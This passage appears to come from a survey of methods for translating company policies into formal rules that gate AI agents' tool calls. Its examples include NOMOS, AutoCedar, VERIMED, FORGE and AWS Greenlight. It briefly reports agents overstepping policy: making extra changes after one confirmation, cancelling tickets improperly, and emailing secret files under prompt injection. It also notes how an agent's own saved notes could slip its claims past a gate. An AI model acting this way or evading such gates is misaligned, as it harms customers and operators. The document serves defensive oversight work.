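Zwerdling and colleagues made a list by hand for the airline tools and compared the models' lists with it. GPT-4o, which they chose as the best overall, found 77% of the passages on the handmade list, and 88% of the passages it picked were correct. Missing passages are the worse problem, because an expert can delete a wrong passage far more easily than notice a missing one. GPT-4o also did worse on longer documents. When the researchers appended unrelated retail policies, its combined score on these two measures fell from 0.80 to 0.65.

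Zwerdling and colleagues then ran 61 hand-written tests on guards for the six tools that change data. GPT-4.1's guards passed 82% on average when the model worked from the hand-made list, and 75% when it worked from a generated one. The guards did worse on permitted requests than on forbidden ones. The researchers attributed this to invented code that prevented a guard from finishing.

With the fully automatic guards, the agent's success rate on single runs rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks it completed in all ten runs rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. The researchers measured this on 22 airline tasks, all of which involve a request that violates the policy. A guard that wrongly refuses permitted requests does little to lower the success rate on such tasks. Testing on the other 28 tasks would have shown how much the faulty guards lower it when they refuse permitted requests.

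Human review is optional in the pipeline. An expert reviewer can edit the rules and examples, and a display shows which parts of the policy no rule cites. The display is a simple way to address the problem of the unwritten rule, since the reviewer can read those parts and decide whether they matter.

### A second model as critic

Mondl and colleagues use a language model to supply the missing signal. Their system writes Cedar rules from the agent's instructions, tool definitions and policy documents. Ordinary code first derives a schema from the tool definitions, so that Cedar's tools can reject any rule that mentions a nonexistent argument. Gemini 3 Pro then writes the rules. Cedar's tools check them for bad syntax, contradictions and rules with no effect, and return any errors to the model for up to three retries. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, uses a scoring rubric to compare the rules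 with the original text, then checks its judgment in another pass.

Unlike Cedar's tools, the critic receives the policy document as input, so it could in principle notice a missing rule. The replay of the MedAgentBench runs measured only how often the rules blocked a run, not how reliably the critic notices missing rules. Across three versions of the agent, the agent tried to write data in 259 runs on ordinary tasks, and the rules blocked 253 of them.

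Two rules fired 416 times each, more than any other. One requires the agent to restate the patient's identity before a write, and the other requires confirmation. If the recorded runs gave the agent nobody to confirm with, these two rules alone would block nearly every write, including sensible ones.

The policy document also did not contain all of the rules. Of the 29 blocking rules that fired, 14 were transcribed by a language model from the code of Hong and colleagues' server. These rules cover details such as the priority code that a service request must carry, and Mondl and colleagues note that nobody could derive them from the policy text alone. Many operators probably also have part of their real policy only in old software, so translating their documents would miss it.

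### A target that someone approves first

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) separates deciding what the requirements mean from writing the policy. The system first builds a formal target from small pieces that a reviewer approves one by one. A model then writes a Cedar policy, and a verifier compares it with the target.

In the running example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician shares an album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. The model first proposes a vocabulary of users, tracks, actions and attributes. If it gives each user a role such as "band member", then a member of *any* band can download the album. In the run they show, the model avoided this mistake by linking each track to an album, each album to a band and each band to its members. The reviewer has to catch a bad choice at this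 point because every later check uses the same vocabulary.

The model then proposes which sentences are alternative ways to gain access and which restrict all of them. The embargo sentence, for instance, applies to the producer as well as the band. The document may leave it unclear whether the listed ways are the only ones, which is the tightness problem from the airline policy. In that case, the reviewer, who may know the answer, is asked directly and has to decide.

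Finally, the model writes one Cedar condition for each requirement. From the approved pieces, ordinary code works out *L*, the set of requests that the policy must allow, and *U*, the set that it may allow. A policy that allows the set *P* passes if

$$L \subseteq P \subseteq U$$

When the document lists every way to gain access, *L* and *U* are the same set, and the policy must allow exactly the requests in it. The verifier tests each inclusion with an SMT solver. If the policy allows a request outside *U*, the model receives that request as a counterexample and is told to tighten the policy. If the policy denies a request inside *L*, the model is told to loosen it. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from a correct policy by hand, the verifier returned a counterexample in which a producer downloads an embargoed track.

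To find out how much this feedback helps, they ran GPT-5.5 on 100 tasks from their own benchmark, CedarBench, which supplies a vocabulary and a target for each task.

| What the model received | Tasks solved | Average number of failed checks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and vocabulary, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 |
| The same plus the target, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
| The verifier's own messages, repeated attempts | 94 | 0.10 |
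| Messages with a direction of repair, repeated attempts | 100 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 both reached a passing policy on all 221 tasks, at an average cost of less than five cents per task. So once somebody has stated the intended meaning formally, a repair loop can fix errors of meaning as well as syntax.

But the target is itself translated from the English. Vatsa and colleagues tested that step with GPT-6-Luna on 200 requirements that had correct policies for comparison. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the right requests in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model generated the policy directly. Three runs never finished. In the other 19 cases, the policy passed all of its checks but was wrong because the target was wrong. In 17 of them, the target required the policy to allow something that the correct policy denies, which is the more dangerous kind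 of error.

The 200 requirements were also easier than real ones, since a model had written them from structured specifications. On three sets of real requirements, covering course registration, conference reviewing and medical records, AutoCedar had to build its own vocabulary. That vocabulary could express 270 of 316 test requests, and the policy decided 268 of those correctly. The vocabulary from direct generation could express 253, and its policy decided only 109 of those correctly, mostly because its categories for medical records were too broad to make distinctions that the rules depended on.

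The reviewer can be a person or another language model. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers, so they cannot say how long the approvals take or how many of the 19 bad targets a person would have caught.

### Agreement between several translations

Another way to look for errors, which needs no test suite or approved target, is to translate the same text several times and compare the results. Two formulas can look different and mean the same thing, so a solver can compare them by searching for a case in which one is true and the other false. An and colleagues use this method when translating a chatbot's answer. Three models each produce a translation, and by default all three must agree. In their test, this cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut recall from 28.0% to 14.9%.

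Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, use agreement to train a small model. For each training example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 writes ten translations into SMT-LIB, and Z3 sorts them into groups with the same meaning. The researchers measure disagreement by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of group *i*. If all ten translations agree, the entropy is zero. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is log 2, or about 0.69. When entropy is low, a translation from the largest group becomes the training answer. When it is moderate, a language model chooses between the two largest groups, and when it is high, the method either combines the leading translations or discards the example. No person labels anything.

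They tested the trained model, which has seven billion parameters, on FOLIO, a set of short logic problems. Its first attempt was equivalent to the reference answer 44.1% of the time, compared with 39.9% for the same model with ordinary training on the large model's output and 15.6% with no training. The small model is about four times as fast as Claude Sonnet 3.7, but 44% accuracy is far too low for translating a policy. If rules were as hard as these problems, the translation of even a ten-rule document would almost certainly contain an error. Allowing ten attempts per problem raised the figure only to 55.2%, so for nearly half of the problems, none of the ten translations was correct.

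Agreement between translations was also only weakly related to correctness. In a further comparison, picking a translation from the trained model's largest group of agreeing translations gave the right answer 25.9% of the time, against 24.1% for picking one at random. Ten samples from one model are likely to share the same errors. If the model tends to translate "you may cancel within 24 hours" as a one-way rule, most of the ten will contain that error, and the vote will select a faulty translation.

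Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, instead formalize a statement, translate the formula back into English, formalize that English again, and have a solver test whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the method tries to work out which step caused the error. This should catch garbled translations, but it looks weaker against omissions. If the first formula leaves out the condition about flown tickets, a faithful English translation of it will leave the condition out too, and so will the second formula, so the solver will find the two equivalent.

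Each FOLIO problem also comes with its variables already declared, whereas someone who encodes a policy has to invent them. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translates rules about the order of events by comparing formulas from several generators, and missing vocabulary was its main obstacle with driving law. Yu and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using a fixed list of hand-written conditions. The benchmarks have faults as well. The *NeuroSTAR* researchers removed 48.43% of the data from theirs after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. If the English has two defensible readings, a score against one reference formula depends partly on whether the system happened to choose the same reading.

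### How much human work remains

He and colleagues give the clearest account of how much work translation takes. For SOTERIA, the system that verifies an agent's plans, a language model drafted the tool contracts and policy formulas, and the researchers checked them by hand. They also went through the policy clause by clause to make sure that every enforceable rule about changing data had at least one formula. This took a few hours per domain, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the model's output. The finished sets had 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer office and file-handling tasks.

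A few hours is little time for an operator that will reuse the encoding in thousands of conversations. But the encoding still had wrong formulas and missing rules, which He and colleagues found and corrected while auditing their experimental results. They had benchmark runs to learn from, whereas an operator may not discover a missing rule until the agent issues an improper refund.

The effort may also grow quickly with the length of the document. At eight rules an hour, which is roughly the airline pace if "a few hours" means three, a person would need more than a month of full-time work to check the 1,467 rules from An and colleagues' 274-page document. This crude estimate leaves out interactions between rules in distant parts of the document, and exceptions tend to cause trouble in those interactions.

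### Exceptions and later changes

Ryanair's refund policy opens with a broad rule that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Much later it lists exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. The AWS software translated the two passages into separate rules, which look like this with shorter names:

```
(assert (=> (and operated (not travelled)) (not refund)))
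(assert (=> (= reason denied_boarding) refund))
```

Each rule is a fair translation of its own passage, but together they imply that a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated both is and is not due a refund. The rules can still all hold if no such passenger exists, so a satisfiability check on the encoding finds no error. A test question about this case exposed the conflict. An and colleagues found such missed exceptions repeatedly. Translating the document in separate spans probably makes them more likely, because the model writes the general rule without the exception in its input.

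The repair is to put the exception inside the general rule:

```
(assert (=> (and operated (not travelled)
                 (not (= reason denied_boarding)))
            (not refund)))
```

Adding an exception at the end of the document therefore requires editing a rule from the beginning. Cedar has a similar problem because a `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule. Adding a `permit` for passengers denied boarding would change nothing until someone also narrowed the `forbid`. AutoCedar looks for such conflicts while it builds the target and sends them back for review. An and colleagues also mention Catala, a programming language for statutes with built-in general rules and exceptions, but people write Catala programs directly from the law.

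Rerunning the whole translation is the simplest way to handle a change in the policy, but Vatsa and colleagues point out that this can alter rules that nobody wanted to change. It would also discard manual repairs, such as those that Winston and colleagues made to their SMT-LIB. AutoCedar instead records which sentence led to which pieces of the target. If the reviewer decides that "the producer" means only the producer of this album, the system withdraws approval of the piece for that sentence, proposes a replacement with the new attribute it needs, and leaves the other approvals alone. It then checks a new policy against the whole revised target. Vatsa and colleagues illustrate this with a correction made by hand and do not measure how well it works over a series of changes. The system can resume only from its original document, so an operator with a new edition has to enter the differences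 as corrections to the old text.

Old tests can catch mistakes made while updating a policy's encoding, but a policy change can also make the tests wrong. If an edit to the baggage rules accidentally breaks the cancellation rule, rerunning the cancellation tests will show it. But if the airline shortens its 24-hour cancellation window to 12 hours, the correct new encoding will fail an old test that requires approval for a cancellation after 18 hours. A person has to notice that the test is out of date, because a repair loop that relies on it would restore the 24-hour rule.

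## Checking an encoding before it is used

An operator needs to know whether an encoding's rules can work and whether they match the policy. A program can find many rules that cannot work, such as one that blocks every tool, without consulting the policy. It cannot determine what the rules should mean, so researchers compare the encoding with references such as recorded runs, a second translation or a separate specification. Each comparison cannot reveal an error that appears in both the encoding and the reference.

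### Rules that cannot function

NOMOS, the compiler that Yu and colleagues built, turns a policy into rules for a gate in four passes:

1. Ordinary code splits the document into clauses and records the section that each one comes from.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules by picking a condition from the fixed list and the tools to block. It goes through the policy five times.
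3. Ordinary code checks every candidate against the descriptions of the tools. It repairs or rejects the faulty ones, merges duplicates, and drops candidates that fail to win a majority across the five attempts.
4. Ordinary code writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence behind it, and a log of every repair and rejection.

The model may only write rules of the form "block when…", and code then determines whether each rule is a prohibition or a precondition. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules more freely, and some were reversed, so they blocked the case that the policy permits.

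The retail policy shows why the third pass matters. It requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation, and the model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is authenticated. But the agent authenticates customers by looking them up with `find_user_id_by_email` or `find_user_id_by_name_zip`. The gate applies the rule exactly as written, so it blocks both lookups. No other tool can authenticate the customer, so every call is blocked for the whole conversation. A human employee would exempt the lookup tools without thinking about it.

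To find this deadlock, the compiler uses the hand-written table of the tools that can satisfy each condition. If *T* is the set of tools that a rule blocks and *E* is the set of tools that can satisfy its condition, the compiler replaces *T* with

$$T \setminus E$$

which is *T* without the members of *E*. Here *E* contains the two lookups. The repaired rule lets the agent call them and still blocks everything else until the customer is authenticated.

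Comparing names in a similar way finds the other structural defects. Yu and colleagues counted these defects across all the candidates the model produced for the two policies.

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks a tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 | unblock that tool |
| The rule demands confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 | limit the rule to write calls |
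| The condition reads an argument that the tool does not take | 8 | 1 | remove that tool from the rule |
| No available tool can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 | reject the rule |
| The rule covers "all tools" and the compiler cannot narrow it | 11 | 2 | reject the rule |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) | |

The model went through each policy five times, so these counts can include the same bad rule more than once. After merging and voting, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

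A separate experiment better shows what would have reached customers without the checks. Yu and colleagues froze a new batch of candidates and compiled it with the checks switched off. Of the 14 airline rules, 8 could not function, and of the 5 retail rules, 3 could not. With the checks on, every rule could function, which is unsurprising because the test for a working rule covers much the same defects as the checks. Still, the failure rates without the checks are high enough to justify using them.

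A more capable model did not remove the need for these checks either. When Yu and colleagues had a frontier model extract the airline rules, six of its 91 candidates referred to arguments that the tools did not take. Another of its rules would have blocked every call, because it required authentication before any airline tool could run and the airline domain has no tool for authenticating anyone.

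The deadlock check examines each rule separately, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules that are sound on their own. Suppose one rule blocks both login lookups until the agent has opened the customer's order, and another blocks opening an order until the customer has logged in. Neither rule blocks the tool that satisfies its own condition, so both pass. Yu and colleagues built a two-rule file with this kind of fault, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting a problem.

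Ordinary code could probably find such deadlocks from the same table. It would list the tools that no precondition blocks, mark every condition that the listed tools or the customer can satisfy, add the tools that this unblocks, and repeat until nothing changes. Any tool still not on the list can never run.

### Solver checks on a whole set of rules

Rules written in SMT-LIB allow broader checks, because a solver can consider all of them at once. In a system called VERIMED, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model translate 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood when the kidneys can't. They then used Z3 to find out four things:

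- whether all the requirements can hold together
- whether the situation that triggers each conditional requirement can ever occur
- whether it is possible to break each requirement
- whether the other requirements already imply it

These checks reported only two faults, both redundant requirements. One requires the software to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if venous pressure falls below its lower limit while treatment is starting up. Another requirement states that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg away from that limit, which the encoding represents as at least 22.5 mmHg above it. If both are constraints, the pressure can never fall below the limit, so the alarm requirement adds nothing. But deleting it would probably be dangerous, because the alarm exists for the case in which the pressure drops anyway. Hall and Eiers therefore treat redundancy as a reason for someone to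 review the requirements, not as conclusive evidence of a fault.

The same confusion between a duty and a fact could make the encoding of a tool policy wrong. If a translator encodes "the agent always obtains confirmation" as a statement about what happens, rather than as a requirement, the solver will treat it as true that the agent obtained confirmation.

Passing these checks is only weak evidence that the rules are right. Hall and Eiers wrote a faulty version of each of the 64 requirements, with a changed threshold, a weaker trigger or the wrong action, and put them into the specification one at a time. All 64 faulty specifications were still consistent. In one, the original requirement was for disconnection and an alarm when the dialysis fluid was colder than 33°C, and the faulty version required the opposite.

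Comparing each faulty requirement with the original encoding exposed 63 of the 64 faults. The exception was a change that the encoding's vocabulary could not express. A solver is therefore very good at finding differences from a trusted encoding, but an operator encoding a policy for the first time doesn't have one. After a later edit, the operator can compare the new version with the old one and review each case in which the decision changed, including unintended changes.

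### Replaying recorded runs

Recorded conversations can also reveal a rule that functions but forbids the wrong thing. While developing NOMOS, Yu and colleagues compiled a telecom policy that requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that passed every structural check but blocked payment requests while the customer had an overdue bill, which is the only time the agent should send one.

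The overdue-bill rule failed a replay over recorded runs of an agent that had worked without a gate. The replay program steps through each run, updates the facts as the gate would, and records each call that a rule would have refused. It then counts refusals only in runs where the agent completed its task, because a rule that keeps refusing calls in successful runs is probably wrong. The overdue-bill rule refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs. The compiler had applied the same condition to the tool that resumes a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. The right repair was therefore to remove the payment-request tool from the rule and keep the phone-line tool.

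Replay needs no language model and no newly written tests, but it can only flag suspect rules, not prove them wrong, because a successful run can contain forbidden calls that the benchmark's scoring does not penalize. A sound rule can therefore have a high refusal rate. In the airline runs, the rule requiring confirmation before a booking refused 5 of the 6 bookings in successful runs. Most refusals at such high rates came from agents that made a second change after a single "yes", which the rule is supposed to stop. Yu and colleagues flag a rule for a given tool when its refusal rate reaches 90%, a threshold they chose with the overdue-bill case in mind. No airline or retail rule reached it.

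The recordings also limit what a replay can show. They contained no successful run in which the agent issued a compensation certificate, so the replay did not test the confirmation rule for that tool. After a refusal, the recording continues unchanged, whereas a live agent would have tried something else. Most importantly, a prohibition that the translator omitted never causes a refusal, so an encoding with missing rules can do very well on this test. The NOMOS compiler had extracted candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Some of the remaining sections may contain nothing a gate could enforce, but a replay cannot establish this.

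A rule that occasionally blocks permitted calls can also pass these checks. The compiled rule for basic economy tickets wrongly blocks changes of cabin, yet it passed the structural checks and stayed below the 90% line. Comparing the compiled rules with hand-written ones did not expose the error. Yu and colleagues replayed 16 hand-written rules over the same runs, and these refused all 228 of the airline calls that the compiled rules refused. The hand-written rule for basic economy has the same fault, so both sets wrongly refused the cabin changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge with the full policy, correctly classified three of the refused cabin changes as permitted but made the same error in interpreting the clause on a fourth.

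### Comparing independent translations

A second translation helps less if it shares the errors of the first. Suppose a model drops the condition about flown tickets in 10% of its translations. If the omissions were independent, two translations would both drop it 1% of the time. If the omissions all had the same cause, such as the condition's odd placement in the policy, the figure would be closer to 10%.

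VERIMED uses disagreement to find ambiguous English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translates each requirement five times at a high temperature, so that the outputs vary. For two translations *A* and *B*, and background facts *C* such as "flow rates are not negative", the solver tests

$$C \wedge A \wedge \neg B \qquad \text{and} \qquad C \wedge B \wedge \neg A$$

Two translations are equivalent if the solver proves that no case satisfies one but not the other. Otherwise, it returns a case on which they differ. For example, the hemodialysis requirements set one threshold for detecting air at flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another at "200 to 400 mL/min". Some translations put a flow of exactly 200 mL/min in the lower range and others did not, and the solver returned that value. The airline's 24-hour limit is similarly unclear about exactly 24 hours.

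The method flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. The model then rewrote each one, using the solver's cases as a guide, until all five translations agreed, which eventually happened for all 12. But agreement only shows that the new wording is clear. The model has to choose one reading when it rewrites a requirement, and the solver's cases do not show which reading the machine's designers intended. VERIMED therefore gives the clarified requirement to the user to review and edit, and the result depends heavily on how carefully the user reads it. If all five translations contain the same mistake from the start, the requirement is not flagged, and the user has no particular reason to look at it.

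Round-trip translation also compares two formulas, but it derives the second from an English version of the first. Amrollahi and colleagues tested it on 150 rules from the Texas traffic code and 77 from the state's parks and wildlife code. When the formulas differ, the system uses a model to judge which of the three translation steps went wrong, based on the original rule, both formulas and the intermediate English. The system redoes that step and any later steps, up to three times. The table gives the share of rules whose two formulas ended up equivalent.

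| Rules | Translating model | Diagnosing model | No repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.3% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1% | 94.7% |

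Where GPT-5.2 located the error depended mostly on its prompt. The model blamed the first step in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. Amrollahi and colleagues had prompted it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When they instead asked it to consider all three steps together, the share of first diagnoses that blamed the first step fell from 84% to 9% for traffic rules.

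The repair loop is designed to produce equivalence, so high equivalence rates after repair do not show that the formulas are faithful. Amrollahi and colleagues separately compared each original rule with the English version of its formula, using a small language model trained to classify whether one sentence implies another. Across all the repair methods, the model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for 16% of the rules that had passed the round trip and 29% of those that had failed. Passing is therefore some, but not strong, evidence of a faithful translation. The model's classifications of legal text are also noisy, because overlapping vocabulary can cause errors.

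Amrollahi and colleagues confirm that a round trip can miss omissions. If the first formula drops a condition, the English version will lack it too, and the second formula will match the first. A round trip can also miss a misreading of an ambiguous policy. If the first formula contains "≤ 24", a faithful English version will read "at most 24 hours", and the second formula will match the first, even if the airline meant "less than 24". All 64 hemodialysis requirements passed the round trip that Hall and Eiers ran, but that result does not rule out either kind of error.

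Reviewers can still use the failures to decide where to look. Exceptions were a common problem among the 26 rules that no repair method fixed. The English version restated an exception as a requirement, and the second formula then reversed its meaning. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also cautions that a round trip is not always a reliable sign of a correct translation. Its method tests coverage clause by clause in both directions, which should catch dropped conditions better because the original English stays in the comparison.

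### Comparing an encoding with a separate specification

Two translations of one sentence tend to have the same form, and perhaps the same faults. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write two different kinds of description from the same passages of a manual. One is a world model, which specifies how each tool call may change the situation and therefore which sequences of calls the manual allows. The other is a list of checks on the trace in one scenario, such as "the agent must not call `create_purchase_order`" when the requested monitor is in stock. MANTRA produces tests for agents rather than rules for a gate, but the method would apply to either.

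An SMT solver then searches for traces, up to a fixed length, on which the two descriptions disagree. In the running example, a manual on buying office hardware requires an agent to check the inventory before assigning a warehouse worker to fetch an item. Suppose the checks include the ban on unnecessary orders but leave out this sequence. The solver can then find a trace that passes every check but breaks the world model:

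```
assign_warehouse_picker
check_inventory
```

When the solver finds a trace that passes every check but that the world model forbids, either the checks are too weak or the world model is too strict, and the solver cannot determine which. The solver also searches for traces that the world model allows but that fail exactly one check, since a single failure identifies the check that might be too strict. A repair loop revises the checks and the world model until they agree, and a person steps in only if the loop fails. Anand and colleagues used this process to produce 285 tasks in six domains, some from manuals of more than 50 pages.

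Neither description is treated as the truth, and the two can agree despite several kinds of error. If the model misses the rule about checking the inventory both times, the two descriptions agree on the wrong behaviour. Both also come from the same selected passages, so neither will include an exception from a chapter that the software did not select. The check also misses disagreements that appear only in sequences of calls longer than the length limit. The repair loop might also reach agreement by weakening the description that was right.

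*VeriGuard* (2025) offers a stronger guarantee, because it proves that policy code meets a contract. As Yu and colleagues describe the system, a model writes the code offline, and Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, checks each function against a contract written as a Hoare triple:

$$\{P\}\ \text{code}\ \{Q\}$$

The verifier tries to prove that if *P* holds before the code runs, *Q* holds afterwards. For the cancellation rule, *P* might require that the booking record is complete, and *Q* might state that the function returns "allow" only if the customer has flown no part of the trip. A proof covers every booking that satisfies *P*, whereas testing covers only the bookings tried. If the proof fails, the verifier returns a counterexample to the model, which revises the code until the proof succeeds.

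The proof shows only that the code matches the contract, which may itself misstate the policy. If both the code and the contract omit the ban on cancelling half-used tickets, the proof still succeeds. When the contract is wrong, the repair loop can even break correct code. Suppose the contract requires the function to allow every cancellation within 24 hours, and the model has correctly written code that refuses half-used tickets. The verifier will return a half-used ticket as a counterexample, and the easiest way to pass verification is to delete the correct condition. Someone who knows the policy therefore has to review the contract. The proof also does not establish that the function receives the right facts, since VeriGuard uses a language model at run time to match the agent's data to the function's arguments.

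### What companies offer

Some of these checks are now available as products. Google's verifier for the Common Expression Language (CEL) uses Z3. CEL is a language for writing short conditions, such as those that decide whether a server system accepts a request. *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduced the verifier in August, mainly for people who let AI agents write or rewrite these conditions.

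Its equivalence check compares two versions of a rule. In Google's example, an agent tidies up a rule that allows two network ports in production but omits the parentheses. Because CEL applies "and" before "or", the new rule allows one of the ports everywhere, and the verifier returns a request that the old rule refuses and the new rule allows. The same mistake in the cancellation rule would let business-class passengers cancel half-used tickets.

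A user can also state an invariant, a rule that must hold for every input, such as "never cancel a half-used ticket", and the verifier searches for an input that violates it. This does not require a trusted encoding, since a person who could not write the whole policy in logic may still be able to write one rule. But the verifier tests only the invariants that somebody writes, and a translator who overlooked a prohibition may well overlook the corresponding invariant too.

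Google promises that every violation the tool reports is real. If a possible problem depends on a function the tool cannot model, the result is "inconclusive". For nested data, such as lists within lists, the tool searches only to a depth the user sets, so a finding of no violations there presumably holds only to that depth.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has been adding review aids to the Bedrock tool that Winston and colleagues used. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announced references from the formal policy to the original text, which should make the two quicker to compare. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a way for customers who have written tests in ordinary language to improve a policy iteratively. Those tests can correct the meaning of a rule, but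 only for situations that the customer thought to describe.

A newer AWS service, Greenlight, applies to tool calls directly and was in preview in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), a language model drafts rules from materials a team selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Greenlight then flags conflicting rules and finds paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. The team can see which scenarios and recorded calls a change would block before accepting it. Only approved rules go to the gate, which denies access to tools by default.

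Like the replay in NOMOS, the preview of blocked calls cannot reveal a missing prohibition, because a missing prohibition blocks nothing. Denying access by default helps with tools that nobody has approved, but not with an approved cancellation tool whose rule lacks a condition. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports that Greenlight also infers rules from an agent's past behaviour to capture practices that nobody wrote down. If the agent has regularly cancelled tickets that it should not have, a rule inferred from its logs could permit those cancellations as company practice, and the person who approves the rules would have to notice the mistake.

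AWS's representatives describe the guarantee differently. ITWeb quotes the company's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying at the launch that the logic proves "there is no chance of misinterpretation". That is true of a formal rule once it exists, but not of its translation from English. Bice, another AWS speaker, was more careful. *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, a Czech report on the launch in Computertrends, says he limited the proof to the policies and the system that the organization has specified and modelled, and said that each organization has to choose its own rules.

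LoanLogics, a mortgage-audit company that plans to use Greenlight, wants to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. Software can search that many encoded rules for contradictions, but somebody at the company still has to decide whether each rule matches the lender's document, which could involve a great deal of reading.

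## Supplying the facts that the check needs

The airline's cancellation rule depends on six facts: the age of the booking, whether the customer has flown any part of the trip, whether the airline cancelled the flight, the cabin class, whether the customer has insurance, and the reason for cancelling. If any of these is wrong, the gate can wrongly allow or block a cancellation, even when the rule is encoded perfectly.

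### Where the facts can come from

Winston and colleagues use GPT-4o to extract values. It can supply any fact that someone has stated, including the customer's reason, but it brings back some of the variation that a fixed encoding removes. If it extracts different values from the same conversation in two runs, the gate may allow a call in one run and block it in the other.

Reddy and colleagues' Python gates read the database directly, so the same record always gives the same value. But the database doesn't record whether the customer agreed to a change or why she wants to cancel.

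NOMOS, from Yu and colleagues, keeps a store of facts that it updates only from the fields of real tool results and from the customer's own messages. Nothing the agent writes goes directly into the store, so writing "the customer has approved this" has no effect on the gate. Hand-written code extracts the facts, which works less well when a tool returns free text instead of fields. The agent's claims may still get in through a tool that lets it save a note with a field such as "reason: health", because when the agent later reads the note, its own claim comes back as a tool result. An operator would have to keep such fields out of the store.

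FORGE, the monitor from Palumbo and colleagues, takes its facts from a graph of the events that led up to a call.

### How FORGE records what led to a call

FORGE wraps the functions through which an agent queries its model, sends messages and runs tools. Each wrapper adds an event to a graph, with edges from the earlier events that the new event used. A model's reply gets an edge from every message in the model's input, because FORGE cannot determine which messages affected the reply. An edge therefore means only that one event *may* have depended on another. Unnecessary edges can cause false blocks, and a missing edge can cause the check to miss a reason to block.

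When the agent proposes a call, FORGE takes these steps:

1. It finds the message that the call came from.
2. It waits until the rule engine's copy of the graph contains everything that led to that message.
3. It collects facts about the call and its arguments, the events that led to it, and the user's identity, which the engine verifies from credentials such as a certificate.
4. It runs the Datalog rules on these facts, then releases the call or blocks it and returns an explanation to the agent.

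The graph is most useful when several agents work at once, because the order of log entries then gives little evidence of which events influenced which. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on MALADE, a system of five agents that assesses whether a type of drug is linked to a health outcome. An agent may look up drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only after a supervisor approves. The approval must be among the events that led to the current lookup, so one from an earlier session doesn't count.

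A similar rule can allow a coding agent to push code to a shared repository only if a security scan has passed since the last edit. The scan result comes from the scanner's output, so the agent can't satisfy the rule by claiming that a scan passed. In a demonstration, the agent wrote a database query with a security hole and tried to push it. FORGE blocked the push. The agent then ran the scanner, which found the hole, and the agent fixed it.

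Like any gate, FORGE has to intercept every relevant call and receive true facts, but its graph can be incomplete. If a wrapped function starts background tasks that send messages, and no other wrapper covers them, the engine may decide before the graph includes those messages.

### FORGE's results

Palumbo and colleagues compared agents with and without FORGE in four sets of tests. The airline and retail figures are averages across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the policy in their prompts in both conditions.

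| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which an injected instruction made the agent email secret files | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Unapproved FDA lookups in 15 MALADE trials | 40 | 0 |
| τ²-bench airline, pass^1 | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| τ²-bench airline, pass^4 | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| τ²-bench retail, pass^1 | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| τ²-bench retail, pass^4 | 71.9% | 74.6% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
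| AgentDojo, tasks completed when there is no attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |

The tests in the top two rows are small, but they show that the mechanism works. The agents still completed all the harmless email tasks and answered all 15 drug questions correctly.

The change in airline results varied widely between models. GPT-5.2's pass^4 rose from 34.0% to 62.0%, while Gemini's fell from 76.0% to 68.0%. FORGE probably didn't cause Gemini's fall, which came entirely from tasks where FORGE had blocked nothing. Splitting the results by whether FORGE intervened is a better test of its effect. Average pass^4 rose from 6.1% to 51.5% across the 33 combinations of airline task and model in which FORGE blocked at least one call, and fell slightly, from 72.6% to 71.8%, across the other 117.

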